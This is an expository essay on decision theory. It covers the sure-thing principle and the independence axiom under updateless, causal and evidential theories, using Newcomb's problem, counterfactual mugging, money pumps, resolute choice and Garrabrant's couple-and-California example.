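The two conditions give different verdicts on Newcomb's problem. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* uses a version in which someone offers you $1,000. Yesterday a predictor that is right 80% of the time put $1,000,000 in your bank account if it expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if it expected you to accept. Whatever is in the account, accepting makes you $1,000 richer. Yet people who accept can expect an average of 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000, or $201,000, while people who refuse can expect $800,000. The sure-thing principle doesn't apply under Jeffrey's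 condition, because the state of the account is correlated with your choice. Under Pearl's condition it applies, and you should accept the $1,000, because your choice can't change yesterday's deposit.

The LessWrong post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* overlooks this difference. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves four years. Testifying is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and the post describes the usual argument for testifying as an application of the sure-thing principle. It rejects that argument because Jeffrey and Pearl showed that the act must not affect the event. Jeffrey's condition supports the rejection, since two people who reason alike will probably choose alike. Staying silent gives Alice the shorter expected prison term if the chance that Bob's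 choice matches hers is above 80%. But Alice's choice has no causal effect on Bob's, so under Pearl's condition the principle still tells her to testify.

An updateless agent can accept even Pearl's condition if the action it chooses is a policy. Omega's prediction depends on the policy, much as the mayoral election depends on the purchase, so the agent can't hold the prediction fixed while it compares policies. The coin doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent can compare policies given heads and given tails. A causal decision theorist will reply that an agent that sees heads can no longer choose its policy, because Omega has already sealed the envelope. This disagreement is about what an agent controls, and P2 is consistent with either view.

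The causal form of the principle has its own drawback, which Gallow illustrates with a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. She knows from history that the library burns, and that one of two generals has orders to start the fire. If she expects to stop the general on the right, she can infer that the one on the left has the orders, so causal decision theory recommends stopping him instead. Once she expects to do that, it recommends stopping the general on the right. Gallow calls a theory stable if its advice never depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each option. He proves that no stable theory satisfies the causal sure-thing principle, given two assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if some fixed value lies above everything it could yield and below everything any other option could yield. The second is that an agent with no special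 attitude to risk treats an expected amount like a certain one. Evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the state of the world, is stable, so under these assumptions it too violates the causal principle, even though it doesn't choose policies.

### Not knowing which copy one is

Shortly before proposing UDT, Wei Dai raised a different problem for the independence axiom in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. The axiom seems reasonable for ordinary uncertainty because only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't matter. But if you don't know which of two copies you are, both copies are actual, and what happens to one can affect what you want for the other.

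In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press C.

You can now treat "I am the original" and "I am the copy" as the two branches of a lottery. You prefer giving A to the original and B to the copy over giving B to both. Both options give the copy B, so independence requires your preference to stay the same if both give the copy A instead. You would then have to prefer giving A to both over giving B to the original and A to the copy, but you prefer the reverse.

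Dai considered avoiding this problem by letting each outcome describe what happens to both copies. "Both of us get vaccine A" is then a worse outcome than "each of us gets a different vaccine", and preferences over lotteries on such outcomes can satisfy independence. Unlike the disappointment that defenders of the axiom add to Allais's outcomes, the other copy's vaccine is a fact that anyone could check. Dai still worried that the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision, which makes it unclear what that probability means. UDT does not need that probability, because its prior is over whole worlds and one policy determines what every copy does.

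A commenter offered another example, with two buttons and a memory wipe. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time you press it. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only if it hasn't paid already. You press a button, forget everything and press again, so you make the same choice both times. Pressing X twice is worth 200p dollars, and pressing Y twice is worth 150(2p − p²). The difference in favour of Y is

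50p(2 − 3p),

so Y is better if p is below two thirds and X is better above that. With p at one half, Y is worth $112.50 and X $100. With p at nine tenths, Y is worth $148.50 and X $180. Independence seems to rule out this switch, since Y offers a bigger prize at the same odds.

The same commenter explained that this misdescribes the options. You may be pressing for the second time, and Y may have paid the first time, so the chance that Y pays on any given press is p(1 − p/2). If you compare $150 at that probability with $100 at probability p, your preference switches at p = 2/3, the correct value, so independence is not violated.

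Single actions can seem to break P2 for a similar reason. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver passes two identical turnings and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Suppose the first turning is worth 0 to her, the second 4, and driving past both 1. If one treats the turnings as Savage's states, turning at the second is better than driving on if she drives on at the first, but makes no difference if she turns at the first. Her preference in one "state" then depends on what she does in another, which P2 forbids. The commenter who defended strategies as acts on *Two Types of Updatelessness* used this problem to argue that only strategies for the whole drive fit Savage's theorem. The turnings are places she may reach in a single world, and whether she reaches the second depends on what she does at the first.

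### Whether policies and actions answer different questions

Some people would say that UDT identifies the best policy while causal and evidential decision theory identify the best action, so the theories never disagree. Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and finds something similar in the work of the philosopher William MacAskill. P2 is compatible with this view because an agent can rank the policy of paying Omega above the policy of refusing and also prefer, given tails, to keep its $100.

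Demski rejects the compromise for two reasons. The first is that a decision theory is a design for an agent, and one should judge a design by how well it does when put into a problem. This test requires more than a single choice with the agent's beliefs already given, because those beliefs may be false of the agent being tested. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, a lesion causes both cancer and smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. But if everyone followed that advice, smokers would have the lesion no more often than anyone else, and the statistics that define the problem would not hold for them.

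Counterfactual mugging passes this test of fairness, because the coin is fair and Omega predicts correctly whatever procedure the agent uses. Paying earns $4,950 on average and refusing earns nothing, so Demski concludes that paying is simply better. Someone who has seen tails can object that the average gives half its weight to heads, which didn't happen, and that whether heads should still count is what's in dispute. That objection doesn't apply in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where always paying does better than always refusing whichever way the coin lands.

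Demski's second reason is that an agent consists of many decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't make them work against one another. Refusing in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma does this, because whichever way the coin lands, the agent saves $100 but costs its counterpart $10,000. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who sees tails gains nothing by cooperating. Demski allows it to refuse if it cares only about what happens in the real world and treats the result of the toss as part of what determines its values.

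Demski also grants that a stricter test of fairness favours agents that update. Under this test, an agent's beliefs must be accurate wherever anyone consults its decision procedure, including inside Omega's predictions. The agent on tails would then have to consider that it might exist only in Omega's imagination, which can give it a reason to pay without appealing to policies. UDT also needs a prior, whereas causal and evidential decision theory can work from the agent's current beliefs. Demski regards it as an open problem where the prior should come from and which mathematical truths it should already include.

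## Whether an updateless agent has reason to obey independence

The usual argument that violating independence harms an agent concerns sequences of choices. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, sets it out in two steps. The first is that people who don't maximise expected utility violate at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The second is that people who violate the axioms are disposed to make a series of choices that is sure to leave them worse off than they could have been. The second step relies on money pumps, series of offers that foreseeably lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

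### Pumping an Allais chooser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes a money pump in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that uses simpler gambles than Allais did. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one with a coin toss in front of it, where heads pays nothing and tails lets you play. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 50% chance of $1 million.

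1. A switch points to A, the certain million. Someone is about to toss a coin. On heads you get nothing, and on tails you get whatever the switch points to.
2. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million, and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. You prefer B, so you pay a penny to move the switch.
3. The coin lands tails. A now means a certain million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

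You are now two cents poorer than if you had left the switch alone. If the coin had landed heads, you would have been one cent poorer, so paying was a mistake either way.

Someone who foresees the third step won't pay the first penny, because they know they'll end up with A anyway. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a version that works on people with such foresight. The switch starts at B, and you can pay a penny before the toss to lock it there. If you don't, and the coin lands tails, you can move it to A for free. You know you would, which would turn your 45% chance of $5 million into a 50% chance of $1 million. So you pay for the lock, although you could have had the same gamble for nothing by leaving the switch alone.

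Allais's own gambles require a different money pump. Suppose a coin toss gives you Gamble 3 on heads and Gamble 2 on tails, the gamble you like less in each pair. Once you know the result, you would pay a dollar to swap your gamble for the one you prefer. Before the toss, though, you can work out that with or without the swap, you have a 50% chance of $500,000, a 5% chance of $2,500,000 and a 45% chance of nothing. Swapping would only lose you the dollar, so you would pay a penny in advance to have the offer removed. Gustafsson applies the same scheme to Ellsberg's bets, so it also works against people who break P2 because they dislike unknown odds.

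### Hammond's result and the way around it

In all these pumps, the agent chooses after the toss as if the coin could never have landed the other way. This is an instance of consequentialism about decision trees, which means choosing at each point only by what can still happen from there. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond showed that, in the terms later writers use, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply independence. Dynamic consistency means carrying out, at each later point, the plan chosen at the start.

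Suppose that with probability λ an agent will get to choose between lotteries P and Q, and that otherwise it will get R. Planning to take P amounts to choosing the mixture λP + (1 − λ)R, and planning to take Q amounts to choosing λQ + (1 − λ)R. If the agent gets to choose, consequentialism implies that it takes P exactly when it would take P over Q if R had never been possible. Dynamic consistency implies that it planned to make the same choice. It therefore prefers the first mixture to the second exactly when it prefers P to Q, which is the independence axiom. The same reasoning leads to P2 if an event with no given probability determines whether the agent gets to choose.

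Hammond also assumes that the agent's choices are defined for every finite decision tree, and that anything that ought to affect its choice, including regret, is part of the outcomes. In a later paper, Hammond derives independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle from the requirement that the agent avoid consequences it could have predicted it would regret.

Since the proof needs both assumptions, an agent can break independence and still stick to its plans if it gives up consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this option, which he called resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent picks the best whole plan and follows it even where it would choose differently if it evaluated its options afresh. In Yudkowsky's pump, it pays one penny for the 45% chance it wants and refuses to switch back after tails. In Gustafsson's pump, it doesn't buy the lock and leaves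 the switch at B. It never pays for anything it could have had for free, but after tails it turns down a certain million that it would have taken if there had been no coin.

An updateless agent with the same preferences would also refuse the late switch. A resolute agent has to have made a plan, while an updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen at the start, even if it first considers the matter after the toss. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objected to resolute choice because it gives this special status to the moment of planning. UDT in its usual form maximises expected utility, so it never has Allais preferences and the pump can't exploit it. But if updateless agents in general are safe from the pump, the pump gives them no reason to maximise expected utility.

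### Garrabrant's argument

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, drew this conclusion in a LessWrong comment in December 2022. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every argument for utility that Garrabrant knows of assumes or implies that, once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where it would have observed something else.
2. Reflectively stable agents, which would not choose to change how they decide, go on caring about those worlds.
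3. So these arguments give a reflectively stable agent no reason to obey independence.

The first premise describes the money pumps well. Yudkowsky's victim pays the second penny after having "observed the coin and updated on its state", and Garrabrant identifies this step as the mistake. Hammond's proof makes the same assumption in the form of consequentialism.

The second premise is harder to assess. Its usual support comes from cases like counterfactual mugging, where an agent that expects such offers would want to become one that pays. One reader objected that Yudkowsky's story contains no predictor, so nothing the agent does after the coin lands tails can affect what happens if it lands heads. Garrabrant agreed that such cases don't bear directly on the coin toss, but argued that the money pump depends on a step people already reject elsewhere, so they should be open to agents that reject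 it here too.

Even without a predictor, the premise is true of agents that already have Allais preferences. Before the toss, such an agent wants the switch to stay at B but knows that it would move the switch after tails, so it would turn itself into an agent that leaves the switch alone. An agent that obeys independence has no wish to change itself in this way, because without a predictor its best policy matches its best choice after the news. Agents of both kinds can therefore be stable, so stability alone doesn't favour breaking independence over obeying it.

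So the argument removes one reason for obeying independence, but it doesn't show that the axiom is false or that a rational agent should break it. Garrabrant goes further in the comment, calling expected utility maximisation a mistake. In the later discussion, Garrabrant was confident only that anyone who finds the usual arguments for independence convincing should also be convinced by arguments for updating, and so won't be reflectively stable. Garrabrant did not expect AI systems produced by machine learning to be updateless at first, but thought that systems able to understand and modify themselves might quickly become so.

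Garrabrant also distinguishes "updateless", which covers any agent that doesn't update and then forget the other possibilities, from UDT, which is a particular proposal. One could give UDT a ranking of lotteries that violates independence. Each policy leads to a lottery, and the agent would choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest, without multiplying utilities by probabilities. Wei Dai, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, recalled that UDT came partly from doubts he had about independence in 2009. In his write-up, he used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics but called this a placeholder. As far as he knows, what should replace it is still an open question.

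### The couple and California

Garrabrant's example of an agent that might reasonably break independence is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston, because Bob's preference is stronger. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, since Bob already does so well in most of the possibilities.

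Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these illustrative utilities produce the pattern:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Suppose the couple works out each person's expected utility and then ranks plans by the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. This measure favours plans that leave neither person with very little. Without California, Boston scores √(0.5 × 0.3), or 0.39, and Atlanta scores √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32. With an 80% chance of California, the expected utilities are:

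- Atlanta as the fallback: 0.6 for Alice and 0.82 for Bob, which gives a score of 0.70.
- Boston as the fallback: 0.5 for Alice and 0.86 for Bob, which gives a score of 0.66.

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but reverses that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of California. This breaks independence and also breaks P2, because the two plans agree in every state where the offer comes. A couple that added the two utilities would obey both axioms and choose Atlanta every time.

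Now suppose that the offer doesn't come, and someone proposes to change their destination to Boston for a penny. A couple that updated would pay, but Garrabrant's couple refuses, because the plan was fair to Bob when they made it and they still count the worlds where he went to California. Even if they had never discussed a fallback, they would ask what they would have agreed to, and refuse.

One reader replied that the job offer belongs in the outcomes. If "Atlanta after missing the offer" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job", a single utility function can recommend Boston in one situation and Atlanta in the other. But the outcomes would also have to include the chance of an offer, because the better fallback depends on it. With the utilities above, Atlanta becomes the better fallback when that chance exceeds one in nine, so a couple that missed the offer would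 go to Boston if the chance had been 5% and to Atlanta if it had been 80%.

Another reply is that Bob could compensate Alice. If they go to Boston and he more than makes up her loss, both are better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum, which would satisfy independence. But he chose a decision so large that Bob probably couldn't compensate her.

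The critic who suggested compensation also thought the couple has no preferences of its own, only a procedure for settling disputes. He cited the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in the 1950s that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it satisfies the expected utility axioms and respects unanimous preferences. The theorem assumes independence, which is one of those axioms, so it can't show that the group ought to obey it. Garrabrant asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, since one person can also have competing desires and want to be fair to each.

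### Choosing a complete plan

In 2012, Benja Fallenstein defended independence on LessWrong without relying on money pumps. She had not found the pumps fully convincing, because an agent could break the axiom only where nobody could exploit it. She imagined a genie that understands every possible lookup table, each listing what to do in every situation, and picks the best one according to your preferences. The genie chooses once and never has to revise its choice, much like an updateless agent.

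Fallenstein's example is a bet on Omega's coin. You win $10,000 if you correctly bet on heads, $100 if you correctly bet on tails, and $1 if you are wrong. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it cancels the game and sends you a book. Heads is the better bet if Omega is still around, and your bet makes no difference if Omega has gone, so you should bet on heads. She sees independence as a general form of this reasoning. But the example doesn't test the axiom, because even someone with Allais preferences would bet on heads, which offers the same chance of winning as tails and a larger prize. A general rule that judges each case separately also assumes that what you want in one case doesn't depend on the others, which Garrabrant denies.

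Her stronger point is that an agent can only value things that happen in the world. A parent with one car to give to one of two children may prefer tossing a coin to simply picking one. Fallenstein allows this, but says that the parent must then value something like having tossed the coin, since a child's 50% chance is not a feature of the world that anyone can bring about. By the same reasoning, Bob's 80% chance of California does not benefit him if he ends up in Atlanta. Someone who thinks that a fair chance has value in itself will disagree, but would have to explain why this value should outweigh how people's lives actually go.

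Kendiukhov accepts that independence follows in Fallenstein's set-up, but argues that real agents live in time and face decisions whose effects compound. That reply fits badly with his appeal to updatelessness, since an updateless agent chooses a complete plan. A commenter also pointed out that the genie's plan can include any number of intermediate steps. If you care about long-run growth, the genie will choose the bets that produce it.

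### Gustafsson's dilemma

Elliott Thornley objected that *On The Independence Axiom* ignores the case against resolute choice, and pointed to a dilemma from Gustafsson. When the time comes to follow the plan, a resolute agent either still prefers to deviate or has changed its preferences. If it still prefers to deviate, following the plan means acting against everything it now cares about. If it has changed its preferences, it has escaped the money pump by giving up the preferences it was supposed to defend.

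Kendiukhov answered that his agent does neither. It has always cared about the whole course of events, so it prefers the same action at every point. Garrabrant's couple could say the same, since both before and after they hear about the job, they want a plan that is fair across all the possibilities. Another commenter asked in what sense a resolute Allais chooser prefers the certain million if it won't take the money after the toss. The reply was that it would take the million if this were the only choice it ever faced.

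Gustafsson anticipates this kind of answer. He says that if an agent cares how it reached an outcome, the description of the outcome should include that, and he then asks why the agent should care. In his view, merely having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it, and a missed opportunity is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what people may rationally want, which purely formal decision theory does not impose. He also assumes in his money-pump arguments that parts of the tree the agent can no longer reach don't affect what it is rational to do. Garrabrant rejects that assumption, so the dilemma won't persuade someone who already cares about unrealised possibilities. They do still have to say what they care about, and being fair to Bob is a better answer than sticking to the plan.

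### One decision and two questions

In his replies to Garrabrant, Vladimir Nesov raised a problem for both sides. He argued that coherence is a relation between decisions in different situations, but an agent that chooses one policy for everything makes only one decision. Testing whether it obeys independence would require asking what it would choose if most of its policies became unavailable after it had settled its preferences, which never happens. On this view, an updateless agent has no reason to maximise expected utility, and its single choice can't show whether its preferences satisfy independence.

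Nesov considers both expected utility theory and updatelessness incomplete, so neither can refute the other as things stand. He thinks that any decision theory needs some notion of coherence, even if its exact form is unclear, and that updatelessness lacks one, while expected utility theory updates without justification. Fallenstein had also wondered why it matters what an agent would do with options it doesn't have. She answered that real agents can't compare every complete plan and need general principles that apply to many choices. This gives an agent with limited computing power a reason to want coherence, but it doesn't show that independence is the right form of coherence.

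Kendiukhov's post makes the bolder claim that work on updateless agents supports dropping independence. He reads the axiom as requiring an agent to judge each branch separately after updating, and argues that updateless decision theory and ergodicity economics both reject this in favour of judging all the branches together. One commenter replied that sticking to a plan doesn't show that an agent violates independence, since expected utility maximisers do it too. To answer this, Kendiukhov would need a case where his growth-maximising agent follows its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated its options afresh.

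In a later comment, Kendiukhov separated two questions that his post had conflated. The first is how to value a lottery, which is what the dispute over independence is about. The second is which lottery an act leads to, which is what causal, evidential and updateless decision theories disagree about. He called the questions orthogonal, meaning that any answer to one can go with any answer to the other, and said that his post was about the first. If so, counterfactual mugging belongs to the second question and is no evidence against independence. Updatelessness still bears on the first question because, as Garrabrant described, it protects agents from the money pump when they violate independence.
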